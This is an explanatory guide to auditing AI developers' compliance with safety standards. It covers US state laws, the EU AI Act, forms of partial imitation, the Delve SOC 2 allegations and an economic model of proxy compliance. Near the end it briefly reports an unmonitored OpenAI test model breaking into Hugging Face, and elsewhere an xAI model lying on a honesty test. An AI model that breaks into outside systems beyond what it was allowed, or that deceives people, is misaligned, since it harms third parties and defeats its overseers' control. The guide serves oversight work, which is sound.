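# Auditing AI safety compliance: how to sample, verify and detect partial imitation of a standard

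## What developers claim, and who checks it

An AI safety compliance audit is an independent check of whether an AI developer does what a safety standard requires. The standard may be a law, a code of practice, an international standard or the developer's own rules. Most such audits concern frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models, because governments worry that these models could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks or escape their developers' control. Illinois became the first US state to require yearly audits of frontier developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts in 2028, so no developer has yet been audited under that law.

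Every audit starts from a compliance claim, which is a developer's statement that it meets a standard or a named part of one. Two examples are "we follow our safety framework" and "we assessed this model for biological risks before release, as our framework requires". An auditor can check the second much more easily because it names a model, an action and a time. Developers make these claims in the reports they publish alongside new models, in filings to regulators and in public statements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

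### The standards behind a claim

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. A typical framework names capability thresholds, such as the ability to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the developer will put in place once a model reaches one. The developer writes these rules and can rewrite them, so complying with them is only as demanding as their wording. For example, a promise of "appropriate testing" is hard to audit because so many kinds of testing could satisfy it.

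Many developers work from a common text, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it helps developers meet under the EU AI Act are binding. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signatories commit to write a framework, apply it, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model.

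State laws in California, New York and Illinois impose duties on developers directly. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The laws require a developer to have and publish a framework, but they leave most of its content to the developer. In Illinois the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and risks from the company's internal use of its own models. The Illinois Act doesn't set any capability thresholds itself.

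ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation manages its AI work. An outside certification body can certify that the organisation meets them. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for making decisions about risk, but it is weak evidence about any particular decision, because the standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do. An Illinois framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a developer that cites ISO/IEC 42001 there gives its auditor a second claim to check.

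### Auditing compliance and testing a model

People often use "audit" to mean either a capability test or a compliance audit. A capability test examines a model, for example by asking it for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and scoring the answers. Compliance auditors compare a developer's conduct with a standard. They check whether the developer ran the test it promised in its framework, ran it before release, and acted on the result.

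Whether a model is safe and whether its developer complied with its safety framework are separate questions. A developer that skips an assessment it promised is out of compliance, even if the model turns out harmless in every test. A developer can also follow a weak framework fully and still release a dangerous model. An auditor may well repeat some of the developer's tests, but does so to check whether the developer reported them accurately.

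Several arrangements in the news test models rather than audit companies' compliance. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which developers give the US government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before public release (CGTN, 2026). Government testers may learn a great deal about a model this way, but they learn little about whether the company kept its weights secure or reviewed its framework on schedule. Under the Illinois Act, a large developer must publish, for each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and the yearly audit is a separate duty.

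### Partial imitation and other basic terms

A developer partially imitates a standard when it reproduces some features of compliance, usually the visible ones, but leaves out others that the standard requires. For example, it might publish a long and careful risk report for its best-known model but release later updates without any assessment, even though its framework covers both. Someone reading its website would think the company follows its rules. Partial imitation may be deliberate, or it may happen because a small safety team ran out of time.

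The population is every item a claim applies to. If a framework requires a risk assessment before every release, and the developer released twelve models and model updates in a year, the population is those twelve releases. Which items belong in the population can be disputed. In Illinois a developer must publish a report for each new model and each "substantially modified" version of an old one, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. If the developer interprets that rule so that fewer modifications count as substantial, the population shrinks before the audit begins.

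A deviation is an item in the population that does not meet the requirement. If one of the twelve releases went out before its assessment was complete, that release is a deviation. A material deviation is serious enough to change what a reader of the audit report would conclude or do. For example, Illinois transparency reports have to list the languages a model supports. Few readers would care if a developer forgot to list Portuguese, but leaving out the results of a weapons-risk assessment for its most capable model would be a material deviation.

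### Who may check what at the end of 2026

Frontier developers in the United States and Europe are covered by five main sets of rules or promises, which differ in whether they require someone independent to check compliance.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Yearly independent audit of compliance? | Who can penalise a breach | Highest civil penalty or fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Yes | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
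| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | No, but the regulator can investigate | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
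| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | External auditor promised | Nobody | None |

### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

Section 10(d) of the Act requires an independent audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section". Section 10 contains the framework, its yearly review, the reports that accompany new models, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on false statements. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15 and the protection of whistleblowers is in Section 20, so the audit covers neither. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the enacted wording is narrower. An auditor can still examine whether the developer's response to a critical safety incident matched its framework, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies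 and responds to such incidents, and the developer must comply with it.

Illinois's duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that first crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days. An auditor who starts early in 2028 will have very little conduct to examine under the framework duty, so the first reports may show more about documents than about practice.

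The auditor's report must describe "material deviations" and whether the developer "has substantially complied", but the Act defines neither phrase. One auditor could count assessments and pass a developer that did eleven out of twelve properly. Another could fail the same developer if the missing assessment was for its most capable model. The Act's wording allows both readings. A reader should therefore look at the list of material deviations before the overall verdict, and an auditor should write down at the start what would count as failing.

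The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that hires such specialists could qualify. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act creates no body to license or inspect auditors.

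The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The clause does not expressly let the auditor interview staff, watch a process or query a model. Yet the audit report must assess how well the company has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for implementation, which is hard to judge from documents alone. It is unclear whether "materials" includes a working model, so an auditor would do well to settle this in the engagement contract.

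To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents, require the auditor to read them on the company's premises, and impose confidentiality. There are good reasons for these limits, since a careless auditor could leak details of a weapons-related test. But an auditor who has read four hundred pages and left without notes cannot easily compare them with another document a month later, or show a colleague the basis for a finding.

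Besides the verdict and the material deviations, the audit report must explain any deviation, make recommendations where they apply, and assess in detail the company's internal controls (the checks it runs on its own conduct). It must also name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and how the audit firm managed them, describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature. The methodology matters most to an outside reader. The Act does not require a sample size or an assurance level (a stated degree of confidence tied to the access and methods used), but an auditor can include both in the methodology.

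Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe their character and justification as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. If the two state bodies request the report, they also get a redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected they might have one, but the Act gives them no right to demand it.

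A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same caps apply to false statements, unreported incidents, missing documents and failure to follow the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the Act contains no penalty for a careless auditor. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. Publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, since the company must publish an adverse report on its own website.

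The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the Act, which could change who does the auditing. A developer that complies with the federal text then counts as complying in Illinois. The federal text must require independent audits of catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's.

### California and New York

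California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the main duties: publish a framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties. The law firm Steptoe noted that the final law left out the third-party audits included in earlier proposals.

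The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without third-party verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of the law's implementation, is more favourable. It says SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify what they say. But it also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The critics have the stronger argument on one narrow point. A state official can check that a published framework and model report exist and agree with each other, but can't tell from them whether an assessment took place.

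California has since begun to regulate auditors without requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting a "covered AI audit" from that date. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which is compliance auditing in the sense used here. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Companies can choose whether to take part for now, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial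 Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of SB 813's sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, calls the bill's framework voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act has framework and reporting duties similar to those in the California and Illinois laws. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in Illinois, while California allows 15 days. Like California's law, the act requires no audit. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. If developers do write one framework for all three states, the published Illinois audit will also be useful evidence for officials in California and New York.

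### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to adopt robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

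According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in early December to hire their auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This order is awkward because an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and each company will choose its auditor before the standards for its controls are due. The accord also seems unlikely to qualify under the Illinois substitution clause, which calls for a federal text that requires audits.

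### The European AI Office

The European Union relies on a regulator with its own investigative powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 lets it request that a developer comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. For developers that signed the Code of Practice, the Commission has said it will focus on whether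 they follow the code.

The two approaches have opposite weaknesses. Illinois requires an audit every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but the developer picks the auditor, who is entitled only to "materials". The AI Office can get access to the model and is independent of developers, but it decides when to look, and a company could go years without an evaluation. The sanctions differ even more. A developer that refuses the Commission documents or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times Illinois's maximum penalty for a single repeat violation.

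## The forms partial imitation takes

The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two ways a policy can fail inside an organisation. Staff may never carry it out, or they may carry it out faithfully without achieving its purpose. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the same distinction to certificates. A certificate can misdescribe the company that holds it, or describe the company accurately even though the certified practices do little good.

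Partial imitation takes at least five forms. A developer may write a policy without following it, apply it only in a narrow scope, comply only around the audit date, or produce evidence just for the auditor. In these four forms, it fails to carry out its policy. In the fifth, it carries out the policy, but the steps it takes do not reduce the risk. One company can do several of these at once. According to research reviewed by Cihon and colleagues, companies sometimes follow one part of a certification programme in earnest and another only on paper, either because managers disagree about its importance or because nobody has thought it through.

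### Documents without practice

In one form of partial imitation, a developer has written a policy that its staff don't follow. An auditor sees a complete and often well-written set of documents, including a framework, a list of responsible officers and a procedure for approving releases. These documents can't establish whether staff follow the policy, because a company that ignores its procedure can publish the same text as one that follows it. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that outsiders cannot observe without inside information, and one of their examples is whether a company tested an AI system rigorously before deployment.

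Real use of a procedure leaves by-products. If a safety committee can block releases, then over a year or two it will probably have asked for more data, sent a report back or delayed something. An auditor can ask for the most recent example. Twelve approvals with no questions are weak evidence that the committee is a formality, because all twelve releases may have been fine. The evidence is stronger if the people who are supposed to run the procedure cannot describe how it works.

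### Practice in a narrow scope

In one form of partial imitation, a developer does real work but covers only part of what it claims to cover. For example, it might assess its public chatbot thoroughly but never assess the version with fewer safeguards that its own engineers use every day. The auditor sees excellent evidence for every item the developer presents, so examining those items more closely won't reveal the gap.

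To find models that a developer has not assessed, an auditor can compare the developer's list of assessed models with a list compiled for another purpose, such as the billing records that show which models customers and staff used. A developer that has limited its scope honestly will have stated the limit and the reason beforehand. One that is imitating the standard usually makes a general claim ("we assess our models before release") and explains the exceptions only after the auditor finds them.

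### Compliance around the audit date

A developer may run its controls properly in the weeks an auditor is likely to examine and neglect them for the rest of the year. The records then look recent and orderly, but their dates reveal the neglect. For example, a framework may require a monthly review of who can copy the model weights, while the dates show that staff completed eleven of the twelve reviews in the fortnight before the auditor arrived.

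The evidence may all be recent simply because the duty is new, as it will be for the first Illinois audits in 2028. To distinguish this from imitation, an auditor can return a few months later to see whether the work continued. Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment for a similar reason, since a single assessment soon goes out of date.

### Evidence made for the auditor

Companies legitimately prepare some material for auditors, such as summaries and indexes. The problem arises when staff create a record for the audit and present it as if it came from earlier work. An auditor might receive properly formatted minutes of six safety meetings. If all six files date from the same afternoon, or the March minutes mention a model that wasn't named until June, someone probably wrote them afterwards.

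Genuine records connect to other records and to later work. A real meeting has calendar invitations, and a decision taken there leads to a task that somebody does. Inventing a document is much easier than inventing everything that would have surrounded it. Tidiness alone is weak evidence of fabrication, because some teams keep genuine records tidy.

### Steps that do not reduce the risk

A developer can do everything it promised, and prove it, without reducing the risk. For example, its framework might require a test for biological weapons risk, and the test might consist of textbook questions that any recent model answers correctly. The auditor would see that the required test was run on schedule and signed off. To find the problem, an auditor can ask which result would have led the developer to delay the release. If nobody can name one, or if a weak model and a strong model get the same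 score, the test is not informing the decision.

Cihon and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the criteria themselves. Uniform criteria can ignore local circumstances, narrow ones can push a problem elsewhere, and rigid ones can stop a company from choosing a better method. Turning a requirement into a number to measure can also defeat its purpose. A useless test deviates from the standard only if the standard requires a test that can detect the danger.

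Companies that claim their safeguards work have more to prove than companies that claim only to have them. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the two states' attorneys general announced lawsuits on 23 November 2026 against SpaceX and related companies over the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. A nonprofit estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, though it did not assess consent. The states still have to prove their case. If the companies did tell users this, showing that safeguards existed won't be a sufficient defence, because the claim was that they worked.

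### The Delve case

The best-documented recent allegations of partial imitation concern computer security audits. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software to help companies pass them. Its main product is for SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A "Type II" report covers whether those controls worked over a period of time. Business customers often ask for one before signing a contract.

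In March 2026, a client using a pseudonym accused the company Delve of selling fake compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) draws on the experience of several clients and on a spreadsheet that the company had left publicly accessible, with links to hundreds of draft reports. The 575 leaked files consisted of 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for another standard. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, in the part that is supposed to describe the individual company. The same ungrammatical sentence appeared in 492.

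These figures count files containing a particular sentence and do not measure how similar the whole reports were. DeepDelver also claims more broadly that clients supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that the rest came from a template. One report was an exception and had its own detailed description of the company. It stated that the audit covered five categories, including privacy, but listed tests only for security. If those were the only tests, this is an example of practice in a narrow scope.

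The most serious allegation, from DeepDelver, is that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final verdict before the client had filled in its part, which describes the system under audit. In one apparent trial entry, the company's name was entered as "g", and the resulting document still included an auditor's report.

DeepDelver describes other forms of imitation from the client's side. Delve's software offered pre-written board meeting minutes and a list of ten default risks for clients to accept. It let clients publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work. Delve also allegedly marked checks as passed for employees who had not done them.

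Delve denies faking anything. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that Delve only organises evidence and provides drafts. It says overlapping language is expected because clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards, and that Delve's minutes and policies are starting points for clients to edit.

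The founders were more apologetic a few weeks later. Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free repeat audits, and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. He also said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen data and mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots. But he described the spreadsheet as Delve's own, so the dispute is about what the drafts mean. The drafts would matter less if auditors later tested the controls and rewrote the conclusions. DeepDelver says the auditors did not, and found that final reports matched the drafts apart from the auditor's signature.

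That spring, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and one founder called this "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that clients including Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to rival platforms. Delve is a defendant in one of the lawsuits over a data breach at the AI recruiting company Mercor, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The accounting profession's peer review body told its reviewers to flag identical testing across clients, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. But in May, Chio noted in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that the allegations remained unproven.

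### What one report could not show

All 259 Type II reports in the Delve leak stated that the auditor could not test the deletion of former customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. They also all reported no security incidents and no significant changes of staff or responsibilities, and all omitted the same word from the sentence about incidents. A customer who read only one report would have had little reason for suspicion, since it is plausible that a young company lost no customers in that period.

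A rough calculation shows how much the comparison adds. Suppose each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the period. The chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95 to the power of 259, or about 1 in 590,000. If each company's chance were 99%, the result would still be only about 7%. Three such coincidences in the same set of reports are even less likely.

Delve's point about standard language is a fair answer to part of this, because companies that adopt the same controls will describe them in the same words, and an auditor may reasonably test them the same way. But a common standard cannot explain why documents for hundreds of unrelated businesses describe the same uneventful three months. Auditors comparing documents should therefore pay more attention to shared facts than to shared wording. Identical facts in drafts are only a reason to investigate, since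 an auditor might have corrected them later.

There are far fewer frontier developers than Delve clients, but each produces many records. An auditor can compare a developer's twelve risk assessments to check whether the findings differ where the models differ. If the assessments for a model that can run software on its own and a small text model list the same risks and give the same reasons for dismissing them, somebody probably copied one from the other. The Illinois Attorney General can make the same comparison across companies' audit reports, although redactions may hide the most useful passages.

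### When evidence pays better than safety

A company can partially imitate a standard without forging documents. In 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues examined how companies had followed up. According to *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), the study documents widespread partial compliance and companies reporting on their commitments through marketing. An auditor should treat a promotional post about a safety programme as a claim that needs evidence.

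Burnat and Davidson built a mathematical model of why a company might choose this course. In the model, a developer sells an AI system to a business customer. The developer moves first, deciding separately how much evidence about the system to make available and how much to spend on reducing the risk. The customer buys only if the evidence reaches a fixed minimum, such as a required certificate, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs, a regulator can penalise the developer only when there is usable evidence.

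The developer provides exactly the minimum evidence. Less would lose the sale, and more would cost money while making a penalty likelier. Its spending on risk reduction follows a different rule. In simplified notation, the developer reduces risk by

e = (P ÷ k) × (H + A)

until no risk is left. P is the size of the penalty, and k is how steeply the cost of reducing risk rises. H is the developer's exposure to penalties through evidence that it or its customer generates, and A is the exposure that independent audits add. If H and A are small, the developer can expect to escape the penalty for most harms, so it does too little to prevent them. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance: the developer meets the visible requirement and reduces risk by less than would be best for society.

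Customers could correct this by monitoring closely, but they have little reason to if they can't act on what they find. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's AI system may be unable to leave. In the model, when the expense of leaving (the switching cost) is high, the customer monitors less, less evidence comes to light, and the developer spends less on safety.

In the paper's worked example, there is a 60% chance of harm if the developer does nothing. Reducing that chance to zero would be best for society.

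| Setting | Switching cost | Added audit exposure (A) | Customer's monitoring | Reduction in risk | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer locked in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 23 points | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 33 points | 27% |
| Easier to switch, with audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 points | 0% |

The developer always stops at the minimum, so the visible evidence is the same in all three settings. Someone who read only the documents could not tell whether the chance of harm was 37% or zero. In the last row, the customer stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find.

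Independent audits are the strongest single remedy in the model. In the example, an added exposure of about 0.42 is enough to remove all the risk, however hard it is for the customer to switch. Liability that follows directly from harm works even if customers don't monitor, and so does a duty to report incidents, provided the reports reach the regulator in usable form. Extra documentation that the developer controls does less than an evaluation that the regulator controls.

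This result depends heavily on the size of the penalty, because the formula multiplies the audit's effect by P. If the penalty in the example were a tenth as large, the audit exposure needed to remove all the risk would rise from 0.42 to about 5.8. An audit could never reach that figure if the most it could do was make a penalty certain. Illinois's maximum penalties are low, which is a reason to doubt that yearly audits there will change much on their own. But the developer in the model is penalised only if harm occurs, while Illinois can penalise a company for ignoring its framework before anyone is hurt.

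The numbers are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson did not estimate them from real companies. They also warn that an audit can itself become a ceremony and add almost nothing to the developer's exposure. The developer in their model can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, so the model explains companies that do the minimum better than it explains conduct like that alleged at Delve.

### Innocent error and deliberate deception

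Auditors have to look for both mistakes and deception. Under an American accounting standard that DeepDelver quotes, accountants are to design a compliance examination to detect "both intentional and unintentional material noncompliance". A single test will rarely do this, because people who deceive try to change the evidence that people usually leave in place after a mistake.

Suppose a developer released twelve models and assessed only eleven. If the safety team forgot the twelfth, an auditor who asks for all twelve reports will find one missing. If someone later wrote and backdated the missing report, the auditor will receive twelve reports and find nothing wrong, and reading them more carefully may not help. The auditor needs a record that the writer could not easily alter, such as computing logs that show whether the test ran, or an invoice from the outside laboratory that took part.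 Cihon and colleagues likewise recommend that assessors use their own evidence and not just the applicant's documents, to protect against applicants who mislead them.

Mistakes and deceptions also tend to occur in different places. A new employee or a broken script will cause errors in unimportant records as well as embarrassing ones, and some of the errors will make the company look worse than it is. A random sample of records gives a fair estimate of how common such errors are. Deception is more likely where the truth would have hurt the company, for example in the assessment of the most capable model a week before its launch, so an auditor has to select those items deliberately. A cluster of problems there at most suggests deception, since honest teams also skip steps when a launch is near.

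If the assessment was forgotten, the auditor can infer fairly little from it about the other eleven, but should check whether the same cause affected them. If it was backdated, the auditor should doubt every record the same people produced, including those already accepted, and check them again against outside evidence.

Intent can also affect the legal result, because the Illinois ban on false compliance statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor can record who knew about the gap, when they knew, and what they told others afterwards, so that the Attorney General can decide whether it was deception.

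## Turning a standard into claims that can be tested

An auditor must define a deviation before counting any, and the clauses in safety frameworks often leave the definition open. A promise to "review risks before release" does not specify who reviews them, which releases count, or whether a brief look the evening before is enough. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, lists six practical questions about such reviews, including how to assess compliance. A good start is to rewrite each clause as a claim that evidence could show to be false.

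### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim states who must do what, to which items, and by when. It also states what record the work leaves and what counts as a deviation. The auditor takes as much of this as possible from the relevant clause of the standard, looks for the rest in the developer's procedures, and asks the developer about anything still missing.

An exact threshold does not make up for vagueness about which models it covers. In August 2025 the developer xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model whose rate was 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project. The two sides disagreed about whether the limit covered this model, and xAI justified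 the release by saying that it did not apply to a coding model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the safety records the company will keep, so an auditor knows which documents to request. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports, and OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning.

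The same framework is harder to apply to minor updates. It covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but staff can discover an unexpected increase only by testing for it. An auditor should ask which updates OpenAI treated as outside the framework and what evidence it had at the time.

### One clause worked through

Illinois requires a large developer's framework to describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. Law firms summarise this duty differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* uses the phrase "extensive internal use", while Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) uses "significant internal use". McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* mentions only deployment when describing this duty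 and lists the risks of internal use separately. Summaries omit details, so an auditor should work from the enacted text and the developer's own framework.

A hypothetical developer made 200 model changes in a year, 180 to public products and 20 to models used only inside the company. In its framework, the developer promises that "our safety committee reviews the risk assessment and safeguards for each model change before deployment or extensive internal use". After reading the developer's procedures and asking questions, the auditor might rewrite that sentence as follows.

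| Part of the claim | What the auditor and the example developer settle on |
|---|---|
| Who | The safety committee, with at least three of its five members taking part |
| Does what | Reads the risk assessment and the description of safeguards for that version, then approves or refuses the change |
| To which items | Every change to a public model, and every change to an internal model that more than 50 employees can use or that works more than 1,000 hours a week without a person approving each action |
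| By when | Before anyone outside the team that built the change can use it |
| Record | Dated minutes, the documents the members read, and the system log of first use |
| Deviation | No review, a late review, a review of a different version, too few members, or use despite a refusal |

All 20 internal changes were to models above one of the two limits. The limit on unsupervised work matters because three engineers could run a model on thousands of tasks at once, and a rule that counted only employees would not cover that use.

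The auditor also has to decide whether one review can cover several changes. With about four changes a week, the committee will probably want to rely on earlier assessments for small ones. That is reasonable if the members record why the earlier assessment still applies. If the auditor doesn't settle this beforehand, one person could count such a change as compliant and another could count it as a deviation.

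### Does it exist, did it run, does it work?

An auditor should ask whether the committee's review exists, whether it operated throughout the period, and whether it works. Each question needs different evidence.

The auditor can establish that the review exists by reading the procedure and following one change through it from start to finish. This takes perhaps a day and shows only that the company could do what it promised.

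The claim that the review operated all year covers all 200 changes, so the auditor needs evidence from the whole year, whether they examine every change or a sample. If the committee first met in March and the changes were spread evenly, about 33 went out before its first meeting.

A review might be ineffective even if it took place every time. To test this, the auditor can check whether an independent expert given the same documents reaches the same decision. With senior management's permission, the auditor can also submit an assessment with a serious flaw and see whether the committee notices. If the committee misses it, the auditor has found a weakness, but whether this is also a deviation depends on how demanding the framework's wording is.

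An auditor should assess separately whether a control exists, what it covers and how much of a safeguard's job it does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, described monitoring that had begun five months earlier and covered all internal use of the company's Codex coding tool through standard software. According to OpenAI, the monitoring gave useful signals about the model's behaviour but checked activity only after the fact, so it could not prevent harm.

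Later in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring that model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If an auditor had asked only whether OpenAI monitored its internal models, the company could truthfully have said yes.

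OpenAI's replacement rule is much easier to test. Constantin reports that since 7 August 2026, new monitoring has applied whenever OpenAI's Astra model runs with access to tools. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. An auditor can list the sessions in which Astra used tools and check for monitoring output from each, then stage a harmless incident and time the alert.

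### Testing whether the list is complete

The example developer gives its auditor a list of 200 changes. Suppose the list omits five internal changes that the committee never reviewed. The auditor could examine all 200 listed changes and find no deviations, but the true deviation rate would be 5 in 205 (2.4%) overall and 5 in 25 (20%) among internal changes.

To find omissions, the auditor takes each entry in an outside record, such as the company's billing, and looks for it on the list. Checking the list against the outside record reveals duplicates and entries for events that never happened. These also matter, because padding lowers the apparent deviation rate. Ten deviations among 100 changes is a rate of 10%, but adding 100 trivial entries would reduce it to 5%.

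No single record covers everything.

| Record | Changes it can reveal | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | Public changes that the developer announced | Unannounced updates and internal models |
| Billing | Models that customers paid to use | Free or internal use, and updates sold under an old name |
| Access logs | Any version that answered requests on the company's systems | Copies running elsewhere, such as in a customer's data centre |
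| Computing use | Large training runs, including secret ones | Small adjustments, and new settings that need no training |
| Reports required by Illinois | New and substantially modified models | Changes the developer considered insubstantial |

Access logs are probably the best starting point for the example developer because they cover both public and internal models. A digital fingerprint identifies a model more reliably than a product name, since a company can replace a model without renaming it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes whenever the file does. For changes to settings, the auditor needs the change history from the system that stores them.

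Suppose these records show 209 apparent versions, of which 196 match the list and 13 do not. The auditor finds that ten of the 13 are listed versions logged under a second name, and three are test builds that nobody outside the building team could use. Four listed changes are missing from the logs because those models ran in a customer's own data centre, and delivery records confirm this, so the list of 200 stands. The auditor should still keep evidence for each explanation, because someone hiding a model would also claim it was only a test build.

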